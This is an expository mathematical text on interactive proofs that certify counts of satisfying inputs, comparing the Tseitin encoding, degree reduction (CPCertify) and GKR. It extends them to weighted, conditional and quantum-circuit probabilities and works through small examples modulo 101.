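The Tseitin encoding turns a circuit into a formula made of short clauses. It introduces a new variable for each gate's output and adds clauses that force this variable to have the right value. For an OR gate with inputs $a$ and $b$ and output $z$, the clauses are

$(\text{NOT } a \text{ OR } z), \quad (\text{NOT } b \text{ OR } z), \quad (a \text{ OR } b \text{ OR NOT } z)$

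If $a$ or $b$ is 1, one of the first two clauses forces $z = 1$. If both are 0, the third forces $z = 0$. An AND gate also needs three clauses, and a NOT gate needs two. A final clause containing only the output gate's variable requires the circuit to output 1.

This encoding preserves the count as well as satisfiability, because the formula's satisfying assignments correspond one to one with the inputs the circuit accepts. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the case in which the encoding breaks long clauses into short ones, and the argument is the same for any circuit. If we fix an input $x$ and go through the gates in order, each gate's inputs already have values when we reach it, so its clauses allow exactly one value for its output. Each $x$ therefore extends in exactly one way to an assignment that satisfies all the gate clauses, and this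 assignment satisfies the last clause exactly when the circuit outputs 1 on $x$.

All three clauses are necessary for this. If we kept only the third clause for each gate in the circuit $(x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) \text{ OR } x_3$, the formula would still be satisfiable, but the input 111 would count twice because the variable for the inner gate could be 0 or 1.

The result has at most three literals per clause, so the protocol for such formulas applies without any changes. A slightly different polynomial gives lower degrees. If $P(a, b)$ is the polynomial for a gate ($ab$ for AND, $a + b - ab$ for OR), the factor

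$z\,P(a, b) + (1 - z)(1 - P(a, b))$

is 1 on 0/1 inputs when $z$ is the gate's correct output and 0 when it is not. It does the work of all three clauses and has degree 1 in each of $a$, $b$ and $z$. The full polynomial is the product of one such factor per gate and the output gate's variable. Its degree in any gate's variable is 1 plus the number of gates that use the output, with one more for the output gate.

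For $C$, the new variables are $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the OR gates and $y_3$ for the AND gate. The sum now runs over $3 + 3 = 6$ variables and has 64 terms, of which five are 1 and the rest are 0. The degrees of the six variables add up to 10, compared with 22 for the product of clauses, so the soundness error is at most $10/p$.

For a circuit with $n$ inputs and $S$ gates, the sum runs over $n + S$ variables, and the degrees add up to at most $3S + 1$. A circuit with 40 inputs and 1,000 gates therefore takes 1,040 rounds. With the prime $2^{61} - 1$, the prover sends about 4,000 numbers, or 31 kilobytes, and the soundness error is about one in $10^{15}$.

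The drawback is that the sum has $2^{n+S}$ terms, or $2^{1040}$ in this example. Most of them are 0 at the start, but they may not stay 0 if the verifier replaces the input variables first. With $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, the factor for $y_1$ in the encoding of $C$ is $-1$ if $y_1 = 1$ and 2 if $y_1 = 0$, so neither value of $y_1$ makes the factor 0. The order of the rounds therefore greatly affects the prover's work. If the verifier replaces the gate variables first, starting from the output, each input leaves only one nonzero term and a careful prover can ignore the others.

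### Lowering the degree after every gate

Shamir's proof that IP = PSPACE had to deal with the same kind of growth. Shen (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, gave a simpler proof. Beame and Lowd (2004), in *IP, PH, and PSPACE*, present this version, which uses an operator that lowers the degree in one variable to 1. For the variable $x_1$ it is

$(R_1 f)(x_1, x_2, \dots) = (1 - x_1)\,f(0, x_2, \dots) + x_1\,f(1, x_2, \dots)$

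The new polynomial agrees with $f$ at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_1 = 1$ and is linear in $x_1$. If we expand $f$, the operator replaces every power of $x_1$ with $x_1$, which doesn't change the value on bits because $0^2 = 0$ and $1^2 = 1$. Applying the operator to $g$ gives the multilinear extension $\tilde{C}$.

One value of $R_1 f$ depends on two values of $f$, so after $n$ operators in a row, one value depends on $2^n$ values of $f$, too many for the verifier to compute alone. With the prover's help, the verifier needs only one value per operator. Suppose the prover claims that $R_1 f$ equals $v$ at the point $(r_1, \dots, r_n)$.

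1. The prover sends a polynomial $q(T)$, which should equal $f(T, r_2, \dots, r_n)$.
2. The verifier checks that $q$ has low enough degree and that $(1 - r_1)\,q(0) + r_1\,q(1) = v$.
3. The verifier draws a fresh random number $r_1'$, and the claim to check next is that $f(r_1', r_2, \dots, r_n) = q(r_1')$.

This is almost a round of sumcheck, except that the verifier takes a weighted average of $q(0)$ and $q(1)$ instead of their sum, and the variable already has a value, which the verifier replaces. The soundness argument is the same. The verifier has to choose a fresh $r_1'$ because the prover already knew $r_1$ when it chose $q$.

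Couillard and colleagues use this operator for circuits in CPCertify, a protocol they designed for a prover that stores functions as decision diagrams. The protocol applies the operator after each AND or OR gate, once for every variable the gate depends on. Each gate's two input polynomials then have degree at most 1 in every variable, so no polynomial in the protocol has degree above 2 in any variable.

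CPCertify needs no sum, because the polynomial for the whole circuit, after all the reductions, is the multilinear extension, and its value at $(1/2, \dots, 1/2)$ is the output probability. The prover states this value, and the two parties work backwards from the output gate to the inputs. At an AND gate, the prover states the values of the two incoming polynomials at the current point, and the verifier checks that their product equals the value claimed for the gate. OR and NOT gates work the same way with their own polynomials. If the claim about a gate is false but the check succeeds, at least one of the claims about its inputs must be false. At the input variables, the verifier compares the claimed values with the correct ones, which it knows.

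Here is the run for $C$ modulo 101, where 1/2 is 51 because $2 \times 51 = 102 \equiv 1$, and 5/8 is 89. CPCertify would apply seven reductions, three at the AND gate and two at each OR gate. I show only the reduction of $x_1$ at the AND gate because the other six change nothing in this circuit.

The prover claims the value 5/8. For the reduction of $x_1$ it sends

$q(T) = g(T, 1/2, 1/2) = (1 + T)^2/4$

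The verifier finds $q(0) = 1/4$ and $q(1) = 1$, which average to 5/8, as required. It draws the fresh value 5 for $x_1$ and computes $q(5) = 9$. The claim is now that the product of the two OR polynomials equals 9 at the point $(5, 1/2, 1/2)$. The prover states that both equal 3 there, and $3 \times 3 = 9$. The verifier computes $5 + 1/2 - 5/2 = 3$ for each OR gate and accepts. If the prover had claimed a count of 6, the average would have had to be 6/8. The true polynomial would have failed that check, and any other polynomial of degree 2 agrees with the true one for at most two of the 101 possible values of $x_1$.

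When a gate's output feeds several others, the prover may have made claims about the gate at several different points. The verifier merges these claims into one, because checking each separately could double the number of claims at every level. For each variable in which the points differ, the prover sends one polynomial per claim, giving the gate's value as a function of that variable. The verifier checks these polynomials against the claims, draws one random number and sets the variable to that number in every point. After at most $n$ rounds, all the claims concern the same point, and the verifier rejects unless they give the same value.

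The reductions and the merging each take at most $n$ rounds per gate, so together they take at most $2nS$ rounds. Couillard and colleagues bound the soundness error by $4n|\varphi|/p$, where $|\varphi|$ is the number of gates and input variables. With 40 inputs and 1,000 gates, the protocol takes up to 80,000 rounds and about 2 megabytes of messages, with an error bound of about 7 in $10^{14}$. This is far more rounds than the Tseitin encoding needs, but every polynomial still depends only on the $n$ input variables.

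### Checking all the copies layer by layer

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, designed the GKR protocol to let a server prove to a client that it had run an ordinary, feasible computation correctly, with a prover that needs only polynomial time. The protocol checks the output of a circuit on one known input. To use it for counting, we can build one huge circuit that contains $2^n$ copies of $C$, one for each input, followed by a tree of addition gates that adds up their outputs to give the count.

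Nobody has to write this circuit out in full. The prover must compute the value of every gate, which takes exponential time, but the verifier needs only a description of one copy.

The circuit must be arranged in layers, where each gate takes its inputs from the layer directly below. Any circuit can be put in this form by adding gates that pass on a bit unchanged. Layer 0 contains the output gate of each copy, and layer $D$ contains the inputs. Let $W_i(a, x)$ be the value of the gate labeled by the bit string $a$ in layer $i$ of the copy with input $x$, and let $\tilde{W}_i$ be the multilinear extension of $W_i$. Because the protocol uses the multilinear extension of every layer, the degree cannot build up from one layer to the next.

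The adding tree is the easy part. Each of its $n$ levels corresponds to one round of the ordinary sumcheck protocol for $\tilde{W}_0$, the multilinear extension of the circuit. It leaves the verifier with a claim about $\tilde{W}_0$ at one random point, which is the value that it could not compute alone. (The two parties could also skip the tree and start from the value at $(1/2, \dots, 1/2)$, as in CPCertify.)

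The rest of the protocol checks this value with an equation that connects each layer to the one below. Thaler (2017), in *The GKR Protocol and Its Efficient Implementation*, gives the equation for a single circuit of addition and multiplication gates. For copies of a circuit of AND and OR gates, it becomes

$\tilde{W}_i(z, w) = \sum_{x, b, c} \mathrm{eq}(w, x)\,\big[\mathrm{and}_i(z, b, c)\,UV + \mathrm{or}_i(z, b, c)\,(U + V - UV)\big]$

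with $U = \tilde{W}_{i+1}(b, x)$ and $V = \tilde{W}_{i+1}(c, x)$. The sum runs over all 0/1 values of $x$, $b$ and $c$. On bits, $\mathrm{and}_i(z, b, c)$ is 1 if $z$ is an AND gate with inputs $b$ and $c$, and 0 otherwise, and $\mathrm{or}_i$ does the same for OR gates. Elsewhere, both stand for the multilinear extensions. The factor $\mathrm{eq}(w, x)$ is the product of the terms $w_jx_j + (1 - w_j)(1 - x_j)$, which is 1 on bits if $w = x$ and 0 otherwise. NOT gates would add a similar term.

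The equation holds when the coordinates of $z$ and $w$ are bits, because the only nonzero term is the one in which $x$ is the copy $w$ and $b$ and $c$ are the two inputs of gate $z$, and this term equals the gate's value. Both sides have degree at most 1 in each coordinate of $z$ and $w$, so they also agree everywhere else.

The verifier uses the equation to turn a claim about layer $i$ into a claim about layer $i + 1$. Let $k$ be the number of bits in a gate label of layer $i + 1$.

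1. The two parties run sumcheck on the right-hand side, which has $n + 2k$ variables. The degree is at most 3 in the bits of $x$ and 2 in the bits of $b$ and $c$.
2. At the end, the verifier needs the value of one term at a random point $(x^*, b^*, c^*)$. It computes the factors eq, and and or itself, but it does not know $\tilde{W}_{i+1}(b^*, x^*)$ or $\tilde{W}_{i+1}(c^*, x^*)$.
3. The prover sends a polynomial $q(t)$ of degree at most $k$, which should give the values of $\tilde{W}_{i+1}$ along the line from $(b^*, x^*)$ to $(c^*, x^*)$. The verifier uses $q(0)$ and $q(1)$ as the two missing values and completes the sumcheck.
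4. The verifier draws a random $t^*$ and goes on to check the single claim that $\tilde{W}_{i+1}$ equals $q(t^*)$ at the corresponding point of the line.

Without the last two steps, the number of claims would double at each layer. The factors in step 2 take little work to compute because every copy has the same wiring. Thaler notes that for a circuit made of independent copies, this work is at most proportional to the size of one copy.

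If a single gate in one of $2^{40}$ copies had the wrong value, checking a random gate would almost never reveal it. Two different multilinear extensions over a large field disagree at nearly every point, so checking $\tilde{W}_{i+1}$ at a random point would almost always reveal the same error.

### Why the verifier can evaluate the input layer

After the last layer of gates, the verifier has to evaluate the multilinear extension of the inputs. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025) describes the end of the GKR protocol in this way, as one remaining claim about an extension of the input at a single point. Normally, the verifier reads the whole input to check it. Here the input layer contains $n2^n$ bits, which is too many to read, but they follow a simple pattern: copy $x$ has input $x$. Bit $j$ of that copy is just $x_j$, so

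$\tilde{W}_D(u, x^*) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{eq}(u, j)\,x^*_j$

where $\mathrm{eq}(u, j)$ compares $u$ with the bits of the label $j$. The right-hand side has degree at most 1 in each variable and is correct on bits, so it is the multilinear extension. It has $n$ terms instead of $n2^n$. If the copies had arbitrary inputs with no short description, this last step would take exponential time and the whole method would fail.

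There are eight copies of $C$. The prover claims that the tree's output is 5 and sends $1 + 3T$, then $4 - T$, then $2 - 3T$, while the verifier draws the challenges 2, 3 and 4. This leaves the claim that $\tilde{C}(2, 3, 4) = -10$, which is 91 modulo 101.

The next layer has only one gate per copy, so the variables $b$ and $c$ have only one useful setting and we can leave them out. The sum is then over $x$ alone, and its terms are $\mathrm{eq}((2, 3, 4), x)$ times the values of the two OR gates. The prover's first message is

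$(3T - 1)(3 - 2T)(4 - 3T)$

It has degree 3, and its values at 0 and 1 are $-12$ and 2, which add up to $-10$. Suppose the challenges in this sumcheck are 5, 6 and 7. The prover then sends the line $q(t) = -19 - 4t$, claiming that the two OR gates have the values $q(0) = -19$ and $q(1) = -23$ at this point. The verifier completes the sumcheck, draws $t^* = 2$, and is left with one claim, that the OR layer has the value $q(2) = -27$. A similar sumcheck, this time with $b$ and $c$, leads to the input layer, which the verifier evaluates with the formula above.

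The tree adds at most $n/p$ to the soundness error, and each layer adds at most $(3n + 5k)/p$. Kim proves a bound of a similar form for circuits without copies, in which each layer contributes the number of variables times the degree, plus 1. For a circuit with 40 inputs and 1,000 gates in 20 layers of at most 64 gates each, the protocol has about 1,100 rounds, the prover sends about 32 kilobytes, and the error is about one in $10^{15}$. These figures are nearly the same as for the Tseitin encoding, but the GKR prover works with $2^{40}$ copies of the circuit instead of a sum of $2^{1040}$ terms.

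### The costs side by side

In the table, $D$ is the number of layers, $k$ is the number of bits in the longest gate label, and $f$ is the largest number of gates that use the same bit. The naive prover adds up every sum term by term or, where there is no sum, works from complete tables of gate values. The time listed for it omits factors polynomial in $n$ and $S$.

| Method | Summation variables | Degree per variable | Rounds | Rounds for $C$ | Verifier time | Naive prover time |
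|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate by gate | $n$ | up to $2^D$ | $n$ | 3 | $O(n2^D + S)$ | up to $2^{n+D}$ |
| Tseitin encoding | $n + S$ | up to $f + 1$ | $n + S$ | 6 | $O(n + S)$ | $2^{n+S}$ |
| Degree reduction (CPCertify) | none | up to 2 | up to $2nS$ | 7 | $O(nS)$ | $2^n$ |
| GKR on $2^n$ copies | $n$ for the tree, up to $n + 2k$ per layer | 1 in the tree, up to 3 in the layers | up to $n + D(n + 2k + 1)$ | 15 | $O(S + D(n + k))$ | $2^n$ |

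## Which other probabilities can be checked in the same way?

So far, every input bit has been a fair coin flip. But sumcheck can verify the sum of any polynomial over all 0/1 inputs if the polynomial has low degree and the verifier can evaluate it at one random point. Many other probabilities are sums of this kind, including some with negative terms.

### Biased inputs

Suppose the input bits are independent and bit $i$ is 1 with probability $q_i$. The circuit then outputs 1 with probability

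$\sum_{x} C(x) \prod_{i} \big(q_i x_i + (1 - q_i)(1 - x_i)\big) = \tilde{C}(q_1, \dots, q_n)$

The product is the probability of the input $x$. The left-hand side has degree at most 1 in each $q_i$ and equals $C$ when every $q_i$ is 0 or 1, so it must be the multilinear extension of $C$. If every $q_i$ is 1/2, the left-hand side is $N/2^n$ again.

For example, suppose three sensors are each right with probability 9/10, independently, and a circuit takes the majority. With a 1 for each sensor that is right, the multilinear extension is

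$x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 - 2x_1x_2x_3$

Setting every variable to 9/10 gives $3 \times 0.81 - 2 \times 0.729 = 0.972$, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time.

To check this in a finite field, the prover states the probability as a whole number over 1000. Each 1 in the input gets weight 9 and each 0 gets weight 1. The input 111 has weight $9^3 = 729$, and the three inputs with two 1s have weight 81 each, which makes 972. The weights of all eight inputs add up to 1000. The weight of bit $i$ is the polynomial $1 + 8x_i$, so the two parties run sumcheck on the majority polynomial times three such factors, modulo a prime above 1000 such as 1009. The honest prover's first message is

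$(1 + 8T)(81 + 18T)$

Its values at 0 and 1 are 81 and 891, which add up to 972.

The weights raise the degree in each variable by 1, which adds $n/p$ to the bound on the soundness error. The verifier must also compute one more factor per variable at the end. CPCertify, the protocol of Couillard and colleagues, doesn't need the weights, because it can start at the point $(q_1, \dots, q_n)$ instead of $(1/2, \dots, 1/2)$. In either case, the prime must exceed the common denominator. For 100 inputs with biases in tenths, that denominator is $10^{100}$, so the prime needs at least 333 bits, compared with 101 for fair coins.

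Computing such sums is called weighted model counting, and some counting programs do it. *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting* (2025) defines it by giving each variable one rational weight for being true and another for being false. The two weights need not add up to 1. Sumcheck can use these weights in the same way.

### Inputs from other distributions

If the input bits depend on one another, a second circuit can generate them. Let $D$ be a circuit that turns $m$ fair bits $u$ into an $n$-bit input with the desired distribution. Then

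$\Pr[C \text{ outputs } 1] = \dfrac{\#\{u : C(D(u)) = 1\}}{2^m}$

The numerator is the count of a larger circuit, with $D$ feeding into $C$, so all the earlier methods apply.

*A Model Counter's Guide to Probabilistic Systems* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Rabe and Seshia, 2019) builds such generators from comparisons. If a circuit reads $m$ fair bits as a number $u$, the test $u < k$ outputs 1 with probability $k/2^m$. Two tests on the same bits give correlated outputs. With three fair bits, "$u = 3$" is true with probability 1/8 and "$u > 3$" with probability 1/2, but they are never true together. Their OR is therefore true with probability 5/8, compared with 9/16 if they were independent.

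*Taming Discrete Integration via the Boon of Dimensionality* (2020) replaces biased variables with chain formulas, each of which has $m$ variables and exactly $k$ satisfying assignments. This turns a weighted count into an ordinary one, which any counting program can handle.

### Conditional probabilities, averages and bounds

The probability that $C$ outputs 1, given that another circuit $E$ does, is a ratio of two counts:

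$\Pr[C = 1 \mid E = 1] = \dfrac{\#(C \text{ AND } E)}{\#E}$

For $C = (x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) \text{ AND } (x_1 \text{ OR } x_3)$, the probability that $x_1$ was 1, given that the circuit output 1, is 4/5, because 5 inputs make the circuit output 1 and 4 of them have $x_1 = 1$. The prover claims both counts, and the verifier checks each with its own run. If the claimed ratio is false, at least one of the counts is false, and the verifier accepts that count with probability at most the soundness error of its run. The probability of accepting a false ratio is therefore at most the larger of the two soundness errors, not their sum.

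Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use conditioning to get probabilities such as 1/3, which no number of fair bits can produce exactly. Two fair bits give a number from 0 to 3, and given that the number is not 3, it is 0 with probability 1/3. In one of their examples, a drunken sailor on a pier moves forward with probability 2/6 at each step, moves backward with probability 1/6 and otherwise stays still. The central plank breaks if he visits it more than three times. A circuit for ten steps repeats the transition rule for each step, using one fair bit to decide whether he moves and two to choose the direction. Of the $2^{30}$ settings of these bits, $6^{10} = 60{,}466{,}176$ meet the condition in every step. That number needs no proof, so the prover only has to certify how many of these settings break the plank. Sumcheck could also avoid the conditioning by giving the two directions weights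 2 and 1.

An expected value is a weighted sum of counts. If a circuit's output bits $y_0, y_1, \dots$ form a binary number $Y$, and $N_j$ is the number of inputs on which $y_j = 1$, then

$\mathrm{E}[Y] = \dfrac{1}{2^n} \sum_j 2^j N_j$

A circuit that adds three fair bits has two output bits, each of which is 1 on four of the eight inputs. The average of the sum $Y$ is therefore $(4 + 2 \times 4)/8 = 1.5$. The variance also requires the number of inputs on which both output bits are 1, and there is one such input. The average of $Y^2$ is then $(4 + 4 \times 4 + 4 \times 1)/8 = 3$, so the variance is $3 - 1.5^2 = 0.75$. The two parties can check each count separately or run one sumcheck on their weighted sum.

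An upper bound on the probability follows from an exact count. A circuit with 40 inputs outputs 1 with probability at most one in a million exactly when $N \leq 1{,}099{,}511$. The prover still has to know $N$, because the verifier checks equations that a prover knowing only the bound could not satisfy.

### Quantum circuits as signed sums

A quantum circuit works on qubits instead of bits. The qubits' state assigns a number called an amplitude to every bit string, and measuring the qubits gives each string with probability equal to the squared absolute value of its amplitude. Amplitudes can be negative, so the contributions from different ways of reaching the same string can cancel.

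Toffoli and Hadamard gates are enough to approximate any quantum circuit. The Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1. The Hadamard gate turns a 0 or a 1 into an equal superposition of both, with amplitudes $\pm 1/\sqrt{2}$. The amplitude is negative only if the gate's input and output are both 1.

Dawson, Haselgrove and colleagues, in *Quantum computing and polynomial equations over the finite field Z_2*, write the amplitudes of such circuits as sums over paths. A path fixes the output bit of every Hadamard gate, so a circuit with $h$ of them has $2^h$ paths from a given starting string. The path is negative if an odd number of Hadamard gates have input and output 1. If $N_+$ positive and $N_-$ negative paths end at a string, its amplitude is

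$\dfrac{N_+ - N_-}{\sqrt{2^h}}$

In the smallest interesting case, one qubit starts at 0 and passes through two Hadamard gates with outputs $x_1$ and $x_2$. Two positive paths end at 0, so the amplitude of 0 is $2/\sqrt{4} = 1$. One positive and one negative path end at 1, so its amplitude is 0. The qubit is therefore certain to return to 0, whereas a bit randomized twice would end at 0 only half the time.

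To get a probability, one would normally square the amplitudes of all accepting strings and add them up, but a single amplitude is enough. Aharonov and Green (2017), in *A Quantum inspired proof of P^#P ⊆ IP*, run the circuit, copy its answer to a new qubit that starts at 0, and run the circuit backwards. The amplitude of the all-zeros string at the end is the probability that the answer was 0. If that answer means "accept" and the original circuit has $h$ Hadamard gates, the combined circuit has $2h$, and

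$\Pr[\text{accept}] = \dfrac{N_+ - N_-}{2^h}$

The acceptance probability is thus a whole number divided by a power of two. *Towards a quantum-inspired proof for IP = PSPACE* (Green, Kindler and Liu, 2019) also proves this by following the amplitudes gate by gate. The prover can claim the numerator exactly.

Sumcheck can handle negative terms, since $-1$ is $p - 1$ in the field. A Hadamard gate with input $a$ and output $b$ contributes the factor $1 - 2ab$, which is $-1$ if both bits are 1 and 1 otherwise. For the two Hadamard gates above, the signed number of paths that end at 1 is the sum of $x_2(1 - 2x_1x_2)$ over both variables. The honest prover's first message is $1 - 2T$. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and $-1$, which are the contributions of the two paths that cancel. In larger circuits, giving each Toffoli gate's output its own variable keeps the degree low, as in the Tseitin encoding.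 A prime above $2^h$ is large enough for an acceptance probability, because the numerator lies between 0 and $2^h$.

Estimates of $N_+$ and $N_-$ would not be precise enough. With 100 Hadamard gates, an amplitude of 1/2 means the positive paths outnumber the negative ones by $2^{49}$, while each group may contain nearly $2^{99}$ paths. Detecting this difference by sampling could take about $2^{102}$ random paths, which is more than the total number of paths.

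Other gates require more counts. A common set replaces the Toffoli gate with the CNOT and T gates. The CNOT gate flips one bit if another is 1, and the T gate rotates the amplitude of 1 by an eighth of a turn in the complex plane. Each path then has one of eight directions instead of one of two signs, and Dawson and colleagues compute the amplitude from eight counts.

### Replacing the gates one by one

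Aharonov and Green also found a different interactive proof for such amplitudes, which works directly on the quantum circuit. Each gate acts on at most three qubits, and the prover claims that the all-zeros string has amplitude $v$ after gates $g_1, \dots, g_T$.

1. The prover sends an $8 \times 8$ matrix $M$ for the three qubits of the first gate. If $M$ is correct, the sum of its diagonal entries, written $\mathrm{tr}(M)$, is the amplitude. The verifier checks that it equals $v$.
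2. The verifier draws a random rotation for each of the three qubits. Together these form a gate $u$, and $\mathrm{tr}(M g_1^{-1} u)$ is the amplitude that the circuit would have with $u$ in place of $g_1$. This value is the next claim.
3. The two parties do the same for $g_2$ and all later gates.

At the end, only single-qubit rotations remain, so the amplitude is a product of $n$ numbers, one per qubit, which the verifier computes alone. If the prover sends a wrong matrix, the next claim is also wrong unless $u$ happens to cancel the error, which has probability 0 with exact real numbers. The random rotations serve as sumcheck's challenges, an idea that Aharonov and Green took from an earlier protocol in *The Quantum PCP Conjecture* (2013), where the verifier draws random single-qubit states.

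The protocol can also prove ordinary counts, such as the number $N$ of inputs that a Boolean circuit $C$ accepts. A quantum circuit can apply a Hadamard gate to each of $n$ input qubits and then compute $C$ with Toffoli gates, which gives an acceptance probability of $N/2^n$. Checking this probability to within much less than $2^{-n}$ determines $N$. Aharonov and Green use conditional probabilities of quantum circuits to prove the general theorem that every question a computer could answer quickly with the help of exact counts has an interactive proof.

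The weakness is that real numbers need rounding. A dishonest prover can shrink an error by a constant factor, on average, in every round by spreading it evenly over the diagonal of the matrix, so the verifier's tolerance must be exponentially small. With the constants in Aharonov and Green's proof, 1,000 gates require about 160,000 bits of precision per number and more than 2 gigabytes of messages in total. Sumcheck is much better for certifying a count because it works in a finite field and has no rounding errors.

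Green and colleagues extend the method to questions that require a search before the count, such as whether some setting of five input bits makes a circuit output 1 with probability at least 3/4 when the other input bits are chosen at random. The prover sends the setting, and the verifier checks the resulting probability. They prove that the honest prover needs no more computing power than answering such questions requires.

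One hope behind this work was that a quantum computer could prove its own results to an ordinary computer. Neither protocol achieves this, because a quantum computer can only estimate amplitudes, and the verifier would have to tolerate errors large enough to hide a false claim. A protocol by Urmila Mahadev works with a quantum computer as the prover, but its soundness depends on a cryptographic assumption. According to *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), it is still unknown whether a single quantum prover can do this without such an assumption.

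### Faster counting and quantum simulation

Amplitudes reduce to counts, so the counting algorithms of October 2026 can also simulate quantum circuits. Meichanetzidis, Laakkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage*, find that they are faster than the standard simulation only for very short circuits. The standard simulation stores all $2^n$ amplitudes of an $n$-qubit state and updates them gate by gate, so its running time is proportional to $2^n$ times the number of gates. But the formula for an amplitude has variables for the gates as well as the qubits, so every additional gate increases the exponent of the counting algorithm's running time. Counting is asymptotically faster only if the number of gates grows more slowly than $n\sqrt{\log n}$.

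Shor's factoring algorithm needs about $n^2 \log n$ gates, far above this limit, and Regev's newer algorithm needs about $n^{3/2}$. Even a much faster counting algorithm would not make simulating them worthwhile. Meichanetzidis and colleagues point out that a formula can directly express that two numbers multiply to a third with about $n \log n$ variables, fewer than either simulation would need.

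## How much work does the honest prover do?

The honest prover's work grows with the number of possible inputs, while the verifier's grows with the size of the circuit. Better engineering can considerably reduce the prover's work per input, but the prover must still know the correct count before the first round begins.

### The prover has to count

The honest prover starts by stating the count. If it ran in polynomial time on every circuit, anyone could solve #SAT in polynomial time by running the prover and reading the count. Every problem in #P reduces to #SAT, so all of them would also be solvable in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. The same argument applies to any protocol in which the prover states the count.

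Knowing the count would not save the prover much work either. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 only on the correct 100-bit password. Everyone knows its count is 1. The value of the first round polynomial at 0 is the number of accepted inputs that begin with 0, which is 1 if the password begins with 0 and 0 otherwise. Someone playing the verifier could send the password's first bit back as the challenge, read the second bit from the next message, and continue this way to learn the whole password in 100 rounds.

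Even a modest improvement on trying every input would imply a major theorem if it worked for all circuits. Williams (2010) discovered this connection in *Improving Exhaustive Search Implies Superpolynomial Lower Bounds*, and Tell (2025) gives a version that assumes very little in *Algorithmic Approaches to Lower Bounds*. Suppose an algorithm can distinguish circuits that accept every input from circuits that accept at most half of them, and is faster than the $2^n$ steps of enumeration by a factor larger than any fixed power of $n$. Then some problems in NEXP, the exponential-time version of NP, have no polynomial-size circuits. An exact count distinguishes these two cases, so a prover that much faster than enumeration would also imply this long-sought lower bound.

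The counting algorithms of October 2026 do not provide such a prover. In *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, Wu and Wang (2026) apply Anthropic's algorithm to circuits with $n$ inputs and $g$ gates. Its running time is subexponential in the number of variables, which can be as large as $n + 3g$. A circuit with 40 inputs and 10,000 gates can therefore require 30,040 variables, while enumeration only has to check $2^{40}$ input assignments. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin (2026) estimates in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that even an improved version overtakes the best older methods only at about $2^{420}$ clauses.

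Brunner and colleagues propose weaker conjectures to replace the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which these algorithms refuted. One of them, called #SH, is that no algorithm can count the satisfying assignments of every formula of length $L$ in $O(2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}})$ steps, for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. If #SH is true, the honest prover cannot run that fast either.

### Counting is also enough

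A prover with access to an oracle for #P problems could compute all of the later messages in polynomial time, even though they are sums of field elements and the count is a sum of 0s and 1s.

To find one value of a round polynomial, the prover needs the sum of $g(r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}, a, x)$ over all 0/1 settings $x$ of the remaining variables. Let $f(x)$ be the term for $x$, written as a whole number from 0 to $p - 1$. The sum of the $f(x)$ is the number of pairs $(x, u)$ with $0 \leq u < f(x)$. A polynomial-size circuit can read $x$ and $u$, compute $f(x)$, and output 1 exactly when $u < f(x)$. The number of inputs on which this circuit outputs 1, reduced modulo $p$, is the value the prover needs.

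In the second round of the honest run for $\varphi = (x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) \text{ AND } (\text{NOT } x_1 \text{ OR } x_3)$, the prover worked modulo 101 with $x_1 = 5$ and sent $12T - 15$. To get this polynomial's value at $T = 0$ from an oracle, the prover would compute $f(x_3)$ for both settings of $x_3$, giving $f(0) = 81$ and $f(1) = 5$. The comparison circuit accepts 81 pairs with $x_3 = 0$ and 5 with $x_3 = 1$, for a total of 86, which is $-15$ modulo 101.

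A polynomial of degree $d_i$ is determined by $d_i + 1$ values, so for a formula with $m$ three-literal clauses, the prover can compute all its messages from at most $n + 3m$ weighted sums, as Goenka and Jhanwar show. But an ordinary counting program cannot simply replace the oracle, because with a 61-bit prime, $u$ adds 61 inputs to the circuit, and enumeration would take up to $2^{61}$ times as long. Practical provers therefore add up the weights directly.

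### The textbook prover

The simplest honest prover for a formula computes each round polynomial from its definition. In round $i$ it needs $d_i + 1$ values. Each is a sum of $2^{n-i}$ terms, and each term takes $O(S)$ operations, where $S$ is the size of the formula. The total is

$O(S) \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_i + 1)\,2^{n-i}$

The powers of two add up to less than $2^n$, and no variable occurs more than $S$ times, so $d_i \leq S$. This gives the bound $O(S^2 2^n)$, which Goenka and Jhanwar quote from Thaler's textbook. For $\varphi$, the three rounds take 12, 4 and 2 evaluations of $g$, or 18 in total, compared with 8 for counting alone.

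If the degrees are similar, each round takes about half as long as the one before, so the first round accounts for about half the work. For a formula with 40 variables that each occur in 12 clauses, the prover evaluates $g$ about $13 \times 2^{40}$ times.

Much of this work is repetition. The prover computes every term from scratch at every point, even though it computed closely related values in the previous round. A faster prover stores these values in a table and updates them.

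### Folding a table

Folding is easiest to see for a polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable, such as the multilinear extension of $C(x_1, x_2, x_3) = (x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) \text{ AND } (x_1 \text{ OR } x_3)$. The prover begins with the outputs of $C$ on the inputs 000 to 111:

$0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1$

1. The first half of the table adds up to 1 and the second half to 4, so the prover sends $1 + 3T$. The verifier answers with the challenge 2.
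2. The prover pairs each entry $a$ in the first half with the corresponding entry $b$ in the second half, and replaces them with $a + 2(b - a)$. The new table is $2, 2, 2, 1$.
3. The halves now add up to 4 and 3, so the prover sends $4 - T$. After the challenge 3, it folds the table to $2, -1$.
4. The prover sends $2 - 3T$. After the challenge 4, the only remaining entry is $2 + 4(-1 - 2) = -10$.

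These are the messages from the first part of the GKR example, and $-10$ is the value $\tilde{C}(2, 3, 4)$ that the two parties then went on to check. In general, the prover folds a table $A$ with the challenge $r$ as follows:

$A_{\text{new}}[y] = (1 - r)\,A[0, y] + r\,A[1, y]$

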